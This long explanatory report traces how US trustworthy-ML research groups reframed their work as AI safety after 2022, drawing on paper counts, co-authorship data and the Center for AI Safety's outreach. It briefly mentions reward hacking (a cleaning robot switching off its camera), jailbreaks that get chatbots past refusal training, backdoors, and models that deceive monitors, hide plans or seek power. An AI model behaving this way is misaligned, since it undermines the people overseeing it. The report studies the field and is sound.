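# How US robustness and trustworthy-ML groups came to frame their work as AI safety

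## Robustness, fairness, privacy and interpretability research before 2022

AI safety is research meant to prevent harm from AI systems. Some people use the term more narrowly, for preventing harm from highly capable systems that pursue the wrong goals, serve malicious users or escape human control. Since 2022, many US university groups have begun to describe their work as AI safety, or as alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Many of these groups first became known for studying robustness, fairness, privacy or interpretability in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data. "Trustworthy ML" was a common umbrella term for these topics.

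Research on robustness, fairness, privacy and interpretability was less unified than the label "trustworthy ML" suggests. Researchers in the four areas asked different questions, went to different conferences and had different standards for a good result.

### Adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel changes that would produce a wrong label. They found such changes for every image and network they tried, and called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered version an ostrich, though the changes were almost invisible.

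In tests on handwritten digits, a network still classified about half the images correctly when random noise made them hardly readable, but far smaller changes chosen to fool it reduced its accuracy to zero. Many altered images also fooled other networks with different designs or training data, so an attacker might not need access to the target. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this vulnerability to the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs, which lets many tiny changes accumulate. They also proposed a quick way to produce adversarial examples and a partial remedy, adversarial training, which means training the network on those examples.

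Both papers appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a general machine learning conference. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces their subject back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a filter. By 2007 there was a workshop on the subject at NIPS, another large machine learning conference, and computer security researchers had their own long-running workshop on AI. Robustness researchers therefore already had ties to computer security.

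A defence counted as successful only if it held against an adversary who knew exactly how it worked and had full access to the model. Few defences met this standard. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that the standard did damage, because reviewers demanded near-perfect defences while accepting attacks that no real intruder could carry out. It also argues that a decade of work had produced little protection beyond additional training.

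### Fairness

Fairness researchers ask whether a system treats people worse because of the group they belong to. Much of the difficulty is in defining "worse". In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed an early formal criterion, that people who are similar for the task at hand should face similar odds of each outcome. If d(x, y) measures how different two people x and y are, and M(x) and M(y) are the odds the classifier gives them, then the distance between M(x) and M(y) must be no greater than d(x, y). Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could supply d, but admitted that justifying the choice was among the hardest parts of their scheme.

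Most later work instead compared how models treat different groups. A fairness metric measures that difference, such as the gap between the rates at which a risk tool wrongly flags Black and white defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used the records of more than 10,000 people in Broward County, Florida, to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The tool was about equally accurate for both groups, but among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, it had rated 45 percent of the Black defendants as higher risk, against 23 percent of the white ones. The tool's defenders answered that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

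Both sides had a point, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that no tool could be both calibrated and balanced except in special cases. Calibration means, for example, that in each group about 30 percent of the people given a score of 0.3 reoffend. Balance means that the average score of people who reoffend is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of people who do not.

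A score can be both calibrated and balanced across two groups only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Suppose a share p of a group reoffends. Calibration requires the group's average score to equal p. If y is the average score of those who reoffend and x is the average score of the others, then (1 − p)x + py = p. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation holds for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

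After that, researchers could hardly aim to satisfy every fairness metric. They chose one, defended the choice, and worked out how much accuracy they lost by satisfying it. They also started their own conference, now called ACM FAccT. By its own account, it first met at New York University's law school in February 2018, after more than four years as a workshop, and aimed to bring lawyers and social scientists together with computer scientists. Fairness research thus had close ties to AI ethics, the wider study of harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions.

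### Differential privacy

Privacy researchers ask what an outsider can learn about one person from a result computed on many people's data. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) describes a trusted server that holds sensitive records and adds random noise to every answer before releasing it. The amount of noise depends on the most that any one person's record could change the answer, which is one for a head count.

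Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any given output by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number chosen by whoever holds the data. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. For example, if a hospital publishes its number of diabetic patients with suitable noise added, a reader can learn almost nothing about whether a particular patient is in the count.

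Researchers in differential privacy aimed to prove that their methods protected privacy. A correct proof holds even against attacks nobody has thought of yet, whereas a robustness defence lasted only until somebody broke it. The remaining dispute is over how much accuracy is lost by adding noise. The 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy appeared at a cryptography conference, and NIST, the US standards agency, now lists large technology companies and the Census Bureau among the method's users. The 2011 definition of fairness from Dwork and colleagues generalises differential privacy, with individuals in place of databases.

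### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers want to know why a model gives the output it does. One popular approach was post-hoc explanation, in which researchers explain a trained model's prediction after it has been made. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give the example of a model that diagnoses flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

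LIME, developed by Ribeiro and colleagues at the University of Washington, explains individual predictions of any classifier without looking inside it. The program makes many variants of a single case, for instance by deleting words from a document, and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most influence to the variants closest to the original, and the largest weights serve as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. The explanation for one post rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion, a problem that the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed.

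Interpretability researchers judged an explanation by whether it matched the model's behaviour near the case in question and whether it helped people. This was probably a looser standard than those used in robustness, fairness and privacy research. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found no agreement on what an explanation is. In tests reported in the LIME paper, which appeared at the data mining conference KDD, non-experts using LIME could pick out which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. Other researchers tried to read the inner units of networks directly, which was the subject of the less famous half of the 2013 adversarial examples paper.

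### A separate AI safety community

While these fields developed in computer science departments and company laboratories, a different group was already using the term "AI safety". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace that group to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Bostrom held a university post, but neither man came from machine learning. They wrote about AI more intelligent than people and worried about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Roytburg and Miller also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members treat preventing human extinction as a moral priority.

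An early attempt to connect this community with mainstream machine learning came in 2016 from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

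- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
- Reward hacking: its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: it cannot ask a human about every object it might throw away, and must make do with occasional answers.
- Safe exploration: while experimenting with mopping, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
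- Distributional shift: it learned to clean offices, and somebody puts it to work in a factory.

Amodei and colleagues deliberately chose problems that could arise without superintelligence. They thought that talk of extreme scenarios led to needless speculation, and they proposed experiments that a graduate student could run on existing systems. Dan Hendrycks and others took a similar approach in 2021 with *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

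"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) focused on accidents and listed privacy, fairness, security and transparency as related problems that sometimes overlapped with them. Four years later, Juric and colleagues at the University of Zagreb counted publications on fairness, privacy, adversarial robustness and explainability as AI safety research, so the broad use of the term predates chatbots. But they were classifying the field from outside, and their count is little evidence of what American labs called themselves.

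### Why most academics kept their distance

Some researchers openly resisted discussing long-term AI issues. In a podcast transcript from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with advanced AI, Conn (2016) recalled watching four White House symposia on AI that summer, where researchers repeatedly insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn also noticed that the same researchers brought up control, transparency and bias when discussing their own work.

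The most common objection was that there was nothing to test. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative", and Amodei said in Conn's podcast that he found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking but that researchers should, for now, stick to the kind of systems that exist. This fits the standards described above, because a robustness paper needed a model to attack and a privacy paper needed a theorem, and researchers could get neither from a hypothetical superintelligence. Publishing habits can't have helped either. Juric and colleagues observed that much safety work appeared only on blogs or as preprints, and that MIRI had decided to withhold most of its own for security reasons.

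This evidence is limited. Conn, Olah and Amodei each wanted to bring the two sides together, and they offered impressions rather than a survey of professors. Quantitative data exist for fairness and ethics. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83 percent of co-authorship links joined researchers in the same category. However, their data are international and extend well past 2022. They also count robustness as a safety topic, so the figure doesn't measure how separate robustness researchers were from people worried about catastrophe.

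### What changed in late 2022

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests reached the general public. A language model that has only learned to continue text may continue a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. Training from human feedback changes this in stages. People write examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. They then rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. Reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model rates highly. If the people ranking prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, the chatbot learns to refuse. In Conn's podcast, Amodei had described something close to this, a stand-in for human judgement that takes less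 human effort, and warned that the stand-in might be wrong. Users soon found jailbreaks, inputs that get a chatbot to produce what it was trained to refuse. Robustness researchers were familiar with people choosing inputs to make a model fail, but these were now failures of alignment.

### Four kinds of change

There could be several explanations if a research group, such as a university lab that spent 2021 publishing attacks on image classifiers, started using the word "safety" for the first time.

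*Relabelling* means presenting old work under a new name. In 2024 the lab is still running the same experiments attacking image classifiers, but it now calls them AI safety on its website and in the introductions to its papers.

*Redirection* is a change in what a group studies, as when a lab stops working on images and starts looking for jailbreaks in chatbots. Its methods may stay much the same, so people can reasonably disagree about how much its work has changed.

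*New entry* means new people joining. The professor's older students keep working on images, while newcomers who have never published on robustness start projects on chatbot safety. The lab's output shifts although nobody in it has switched topics, and a reader could tell this only by checking the authors' publication records.

*Change of belief* means that researchers come to share the concern with catastrophic risk. The professor, who might have laughed at the remark about Mars in 2016, now thinks that AI could kill a great many people. The lab may redirect its work as a result, or its publications may not change at all, in which case the only way to learn that the professor's beliefs have changed is to ask.

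## How much academic safety research grew after 2022

One way to measure the growth is to count safety papers at the conferences where machine learning researchers publish, though the result depends heavily on which papers count as safety. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected the 69,290 main-track papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, three cover language processing, and three, including FAccT, cover ethics. Silva and Oduro mainly wanted to study how rarely safety research deals with harm to Black people, but they first had to identify the safety papers.

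Silva and Oduro used language models to filter the papers by title and abstract in two stages. First, a cheap model put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They told it to put doubtful papers in ethics or safety, because papers dropped at this stage would not be reconsidered. This left 8,374 papers. Then a model with longer instructions scored how central the ethics or safety concern was to each paper, from 1 (a side note) to 3 (the primary goal). Silva and Oduro discarded the papers that scored 1, which left 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

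They defined safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. This split the older trustworthy-ML topics among the classes. Fairness and differential privacy went into ethics. Attacks on image classifiers counted as reliability and attacks on language models as safety. Post-hoc explanations went mostly into reliability, while research on networks' internal representations counted as safety, even in toy models.

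On this definition, safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 percent of accepted papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 percent) in 2025. The conferences accepted 160 safety papers from 2020 through 2022 and another 160 in 2023. The share grew most in 2024, from 1.5 percent to 4.0 percent (580 papers). Papers take months to write and review, so much of the work that appeared in 2024 probably began in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

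The growth of the conferences, which nearly tripled in size over the period, explains little of the increase. If safety had kept its 2020 share, there would have been about 100 safety papers in 2025. Ethics papers grew roughly in line with the conferences, from 318 to 1,213, and stayed between 5 and 7 percent of the total. Safety passed ethics in 2025 by 69 papers. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, safety led by 1,255 papers to 836.

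### What the safety papers study

Interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming (422) and alignment training (398) made up 72 percent of the safety papers. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures. Adversarial robustness, counted as a separate topic, had 127 papers.

Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about the topics most closely tied to catastrophic risk. Fourteen dealt with scheming and deception by models, 11 with tests for dangerous capabilities, 2 with control (preventing damage by a model that may be misaligned) and 1 with biological risks. A researcher might also write about jailbreaks out of concern about catastrophic risk.

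The conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Papers on interpretability, grouped with a handful on monitoring, grew about 22-fold, from about 19 to about 417, and rose from about 0.3 to 2.1 percent of all accepted papers. Their share of safety papers fell from 55.9 to 32.5 percent because other safety topics grew faster overall. Attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations together went from about 6 papers to about 770, or from 18 to 60 percent of safety papers. Even agent foundations, a highly theoretical topic whose share fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent, went from about 6 papers to about 8.

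### How reliable the labels are

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro reran both stages on samples of papers with a model from a different family. After weighting the sample to match the full collection, they found that the two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage. The models agreed 85 percent of the time on the second-stage filter, but most papers passed that filter, so two models that passed most papers at random would also agree often.

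Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 for the first stage but only 0.46 for the filter. Observed agreement for the filter was 85 percent, which implies chance agreement of about 72 percent, since (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) is about 0.46.

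Silva and Oduro answer that kappa is known to fall sharply when one label dominates, and that Gwet's AC1, which is less prone to this, was 0.79. One of them also labelled the disputed papers by hand and agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 disputes over the filter. This is some reassurance, though the labeller was applying the study's own definitions to its own results.

The filter makes the growth look much larger. Silva and Oduro report that safety's share of papers was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher before filtering in every year. The unfiltered share therefore rose from roughly 2 percent in 2020 to roughly 8 percent in 2025, about a fourfold increase, compared with thirteenfold after filtering. Both sets of figures show a rise of about six percentage points, which is probably the better number to remember because the thirteenfold increase owes so much to a tiny starting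 share. Safety's 69-paper lead over ethics is also too small to trust with a filter like this.

### A similar count up to 2026

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives yearly figures for three general machine learning conferences: ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS.

| Year | Safety share | Number of safety papers | All papers accepted |
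|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The shares are close to those in Silva and Oduro's count, and the jump comes in the same year. But this agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the two studies covered many of the same papers, used DeepSeek models, and sorted papers into almost identical classes.

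The two counts also differ on the early years. In the LessWrong count, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva and Oduro put more than half of the 2020 safety papers under interpretability and monitoring. With so few papers a year, a few borderline classifications can change the ranking. The four topics closest to catastrophic risk also made up a larger share of the LessWrong count, at 101 of 2,328 papers, or 4.3 percent.

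The LessWrong team also searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a connection in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. Dedicated safety organisations did publish more, but about 85 percent of the increase came from papers with no detected link to the established safety community. The search probably missed about a tenth of affiliations, which would not change this share much.

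### Counts that include robustness and fairness

Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition of safety. Their 114 safety keywords included "explainability", "AI robustness" and "out-of-distribution", which refers to inputs unlike the training data. They also drew up 102 ethics keywords, kept the papers that matched at least one keyword from either list, and had a language model discard those that weren't about either subject. Of the 6,442 remaining papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

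Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of these papers in their own collection and compared the labels. The two studies agreed on 81 percent of the ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller's model had classed 1,882 papers as safety, but Silva and Oduro's first stage, which used a narrower definition, put only 27 percent of those (about 514) in safety. It put 31 percent in reliability, 32 percent in general machine learning and the rest in ethics. A lab that published only attacks on image classifiers would count as a safety lab under Roytburg and Miller's definition but not under Silva and Oduro's.

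Research that fits the broad definition was growing well before ChatGPT. Juric and colleagues searched three databases for publications from 1985 to 2019 and found a marked increase from 2015, with interpretability contributing the most. They adjusted their searches until about 90 percent of the sampled results were relevant, but did not read all of the papers, and noted that growth in the number of journals and conferences could have biased their results. Much of the research they counted had little connection to the people worried about superintelligence. The journal with the most technical safety articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and common keywords included decision trees and fuzzy systems.

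The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University has made the broadest counts. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. That covers robustness, explainability and bias, but not most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022 and found that the field grew 315 percent over that period. The next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 and found that the field grew 312 percent. Safety made up only about 2 percent of AI research in both editions because the rest of AI was growing too.

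A keyword count in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows a similar pattern at six conferences. Papers on "responsible AI", an umbrella term much like trustworthy ML, rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, though their share at the four general conferences has stayed near 8 percent since 2019. Among these papers, those on security and safety nearly doubled from 276 in 2023 to 521 in 2024, then reached 641 in 2025, which made them the largest group. Fairness papers also nearly doubled in 2024, from 212 to 408.

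The broad and narrow counts are compatible. By Stanford HAI's measure, robustness, fairness, privacy and interpretability together make up about the same share of papers at general conferences as in 2019. The share on highly capable systems has grown substantially. The most natural reading is that researchers shifted toward highly capable systems within a field whose overall share stayed about the same, although the keywords and conferences differ too much between the studies to prove it.

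### Figures for the United States

The growth described so far is international. For US groups, the best evidence is ETO's Research Almanac, an online database that now covers 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 AI safety articles with at least one author at a US organisation. US output grew 66 percent over the period, compared with 119 percent for the UK, 139 percent for Germany and 365 percent for China. The United States produced by far the most articles, but its output grew the slowest among the ten leading countries.

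The fall in the US share of safety research across ETO's three editions, from 40 to 30 to 21 percent, probably reflects a change in the data rather than a collapse in the US share. Thirty percent of 45,000 is 13,500 US articles for 2018 to 2023, but the latest edition has only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. The later window replaces 2018 with 2024, so the US total should have risen if US output was growing. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions that the data on authors' affiliations changed between the two editions, which likely explains the lower count. It is therefore safer to measure growth within a single edition than to compare editions.

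ETO also defines American research broadly. Its *Documentation* explains that an article counts for a country if any author lists an organisation there, so a paper from Texas and Tokyo counts once for each country. The US figures therefore include work by companies and by foreign groups with one American co-author. Among US universities, Carnegie Mellon had the most articles (646), followed by MIT (452), Stanford (445) and Berkeley (412). These totals cover the whole period, so they don't measure growth.

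In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted 6,104 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Of these, 795 concerned safety or reliability, including ethics and bias. After adjusting for how many of each paper's authors worked at these universities, Strauss and colleagues put the share at 12 percent, against 16 percent for five leading AI companies. So US academics who worked on generative AI were, if anything, a little less likely than company researchers to study its safety. The published totals combine all the years, so they don't show whether the universities' share rose after 2022.

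Stanford HAI's count of responsible AI papers from the United States fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while its count for China rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing overall. Still, it would be strange for US output to halve in a year when the worldwide total grew by 19 percent. A change in the affiliation data could produce the same pattern, as it probably did in ETO's data, so this comparison alone doesn't show that US researchers abandoned the subject.

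### Who writes papers with whom

If fairness or privacy researchers had moved into safety in large numbers, the two communities would probably share many authors. Roytburg and Miller measured this overlap by building a network of authors, linking any two who had written a paper together. They included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection. They classified people whose papers matched only safety keywords as safety authors, those whose papers matched only ethics keywords as ethics authors, and everyone else as "mixed".

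Of the links between authors, 83.1 percent joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. This share is a measure of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. If the 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors had formed links at random, the share would have been about 50 percent.

The 83.1 percent figure appears to leave out the mixed authors, however. Roytburg and Miller also report homophily of 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors. If only those two groups are counted, these rates imply about 77 links between ethics authors and 36 links across the divide for every 100 links between safety authors. Same-group links would then be 177 of 213, which matches the reported 83.1 percent. Safety and ethics specialists rarely write together, but 51 percent of the regular authors in the network are mixed, meaning they have published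 on both sides or in between.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connections between safety and ethics depend on very few people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors appeared in 58 percent of these chains. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 90.7 percent.

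Their own control test weakens the argument about the chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1 percent still lay on 52.9 percent of the chains, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everybody. Safety authors are also not unusually distant from ethics authors. A chain of co-authors connects 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, which is below the 21.5 percent expected by chance but above the 15.0 percent for pairs of ethics authors.

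### Which kinds of change the counts can detect

Paper counts cannot distinguish existing researchers relabelling their work as safety from new researchers entering the field. If a conference accepts ten more safety papers than the year before, ten established robustness researchers may have rewritten their introductions to mention safety, or ten new doctoral students may have started working on chatbots.

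The definition of safety research affects how much relabelling can add to the count. ETO counts robustness papers as safety research whatever they are called, so a new label should make little difference to its figures. Silva and Oduro's definition should exclude an attack on an image classifier, even if the abstract mentions AI safety. But they gave their models only titles and abstracts, and their filter measured how central safety was to a paper's framing, so rewriting the abstract could easily get a borderline paper counted.

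The growth of red-teaming and alignment training shows that researchers as a whole were producing different work in 2025 than in 2020, not just relabeling the same work, but it does not show that individual researchers changed subject.

People new to the field probably account for much of the growth, if safety resembles the rest of computer science. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all long-run growth in computer science papers to a rising number of authors, rather than to more papers per author. That was still mostly true between 2022 and 2025. But people new to safety aren't necessarily new to research. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 78 percent of the 20,690 authors appear on just one paper. Some of them are presumably new students, and others may be professors who tried the subject once.

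None of these counts reliably measures changes of belief. Telling the four kinds of change apart would require tracking individual US researchers who published on robustness, fairness, privacy or interpretability before 2022 through their later papers, and asking them why they changed. None of these studies did that. Roytburg and Miller have records for individual authors, which would be a start, but their published results combine all six years and all countries.

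## The Center for AI Safety's recruitment of machine learning academics

Some of the shift was deliberate. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, began trying to draw mainstream machine learning researchers into safety work. He continued the effort as director of the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit in San Francisco. He described his strategy publicly, so his hopes can be compared with what happened.

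### An agenda made of familiar problems

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, proposed a research agenda for the field. The four authors worked at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. They defined ML safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but severe events. Each of their four problem areas included topics that academics already studied:

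- *Robustness* means withstanding hazards. It covers adversarial examples and unusual events, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down.
- *Monitoring* means spotting hazards. It covers anomaly detection (noticing inputs unlike the training data), accurate estimates of a model's own confidence, and the search for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.
- *Alignment* means giving systems the right goals. It covers learning human values and preventing "proxy gaming", of which reward hacking is one form.
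- *Systemic safety*, which Hendrycks also called external safety, means reducing dangers in a system's surroundings. It covers machine learning for cybersecurity and for forecasting, which could help leaders make better decisions in a crisis.

A robustness researcher could join in without changing their research much. Most work on adversarial examples allowed only small changes to an image. Hendrycks and colleagues asked for research on a broader range of attacks, since somebody who rotates a copyrighted picture to get it past a filter doesn't care whether people can see the change. They also tied robustness to alignment. If one neural network scores the behaviour of another, as a reward model does for a chatbot, training can push the second network towards outputs that the first scores wrongly. The scoring network therefore has to withstand something very like an adversarial attack.

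The agenda had less to offer researchers in privacy and fairness. Hendrycks and colleagues strongly supported both subjects but placed them outside the paper's scope, as related work on the consequences of machine learning for society. They did include fairness among the values that a system might learn. The agenda was partly relevant to interpretability researchers, because it included narrower problems, such as making models honest and detecting abilities that their designers don't know about, rather than a broad call for interpretability.

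### Different reasons for different readers

Hendrycks explained the strategy in a commentary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest for people interested in AI safety. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, which would take thousands of people, far more than the effective altruism movement could supply. He thought most academics would refuse to consider research that was only about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks), so the paper avoided the term. It also referred to existential risk only indirectly, sometimes with the phrase "permanent catastrophe".

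Hendrycks planned to win academics over by offering them interesting problems and trying to make safety work prestigious, rather than with philosophical arguments. He also told the alignment community to stop being territorial. He thought the field would not grow if its members sneered at people who studied adversarial examples or shut out capable researchers who had no interest in effective altruism or internet forums.

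The commentary then explained how each problem related to existential risk. Some of these explanations differed considerably from the ones in the paper:

| Problem | A reason in the paper | A reason in the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Operators of high-risk systems need warning of unfamiliar hazards | It could help detect engineered microorganisms and rogue AI |
| Backdoors | An intruder could fool a face recognition system by wearing a particular piece of jewellery | Finding them is practice for detecting AI that behaves well until it suddenly turns on people |
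| Cybersecurity | AI could make cyberattacks easier and more damaging | Stolen AI models might spread, which could be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons |

The difference was partly one of emphasis. The paper discusses models that deceive their monitors or seek power, and it links adversarial robustness to proxy gaming, but these passages appear among many pages on stop signs, malware and weather forecasts.

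Hendrycks and a co-author were blunter in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of forum posts, where they wrote that much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. *Pragmatic AI Safety* revisited many of the same areas with existential risk included as a motive, and added less familiar ones, such as discouraging models from acquiring power. They thought "faithful outputs" was "a very easy sell to the ML community". They discussed it under honest AI, which they wanted partly so that a model could not hide its plans until it was too late to stop it.

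The same year, Hendrycks began to make the case for reducing existential risk openly to researchers. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrowed a rule of thumb from safety engineering:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Drivers can reduce the risk of a crash by slowing down (less hazard), choosing safer roads (less exposure) or wearing a seatbelt (less vulnerability). Similarly, alignment makes an AI system less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure to hazards, robustness reduces vulnerability, and systemic safety can reduce all three. This formula gave adversarial robustness a place in an account of existential risk, though nobody could put real numbers into it, and Hendrycks and Mazeika did not try. They also supplied a worksheet to help researchers work out how their own papers fitted in.

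Hendrycks and Mazeika also thought that safety research should improve safety by more than ordinary progress would. For example, more accurate image classifiers tend to be better at flagging unfamiliar images, so a new method might do well on an anomaly detection test only because it makes the classifier more accurate overall. They asked researchers to report a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety, and the Center's staff later extended this request to safety benchmarks. By this standard, some work that academics could easily have called safety research, such as making language models more accurate, would not qualify.

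### Prizes, courses and socials

The Center for AI Safety gave academics practical reasons to take part. Its *CAIS Field Building* page lists, among past projects, three best-paper prizes for adversarial robustness at ECCV 2022, a computer vision conference. To win, researchers had to look beyond small pixel changes, for instance at visible attacks or attacks that the defender had not foreseen, as the 2021 agenda had recommended. The prizes encouraged robustness researchers to redirect their work without leaving their field or their usual conference.

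A competition at NeurIPS in 2022 invited teams to find backdoors in neural networks. The 2023 competition added a track on red-teaming language models and attracted more than 125 teams, according to the Center for AI Safety (2023). The Center also helped run workshops at NeurIPS and socials at the big machine learning conferences. Roughly 300 researchers came to each of two socials in 2023.

The Center for AI Safety offered newcomers an online course in ML safety. About 100 students, researchers and engineers took it in two groups in 2023. Undergraduates and master's students who found a research mentor could apply for $2,000 scholarships. A broader textbook followed in December 2024, with its own online course for 240 participants.

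SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks, offered $250,000 in prizes, three of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Its categories were robustness, monitoring, alignment and "safety applications", which closely follow the 2021 agenda. The Center for AI Safety (2024) reported that 120 researchers had registered and that Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the prizes. Benchmarks suited the strategy well because academics know how to build them and compete on them. Hendrycks and Mazeika had also argued that a good benchmark can turn a vague goal into something a large community works on.

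Most of these figures only measure attendance, and a researcher at a social may have worked on safety for years or come with a friend.

### Free computing for professors

The Center made a more substantial offer in February 2023, when it began giving safety researchers free use of a compute cluster that eventually had 256 Nvidia A100s, powerful chips for training and running large models. Because capacity was limited, the Center said on its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* page, applications were "primarily for professors". It referred researchers to its course and to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for suitable topics, and would consider others if applicants could justify their effect on ML safety. Professors who wanted the chips therefore had a good reason to describe their projects in the agenda's terms.

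By November 2023 the cluster had about 200 users on 63 projects, who had produced 32 papers. By the end of 2024 it had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them that year. When the Center for AI Safety surveyed users, 70 percent of the labs that responded said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster, and the rest said it had sped them up significantly. Labs that rely on free computing are not fully impartial judges of its value, but many plausibly could not have paid for it themselves.

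Still, the cluster can explain only a small part of the growth in safety research. Even if all 109 cluster papers had met Silva and Oduro's definition of safety and appeared at the conferences they studied, the cluster would make up less than 15 percent of the safety papers they counted for 2023 and 2024.

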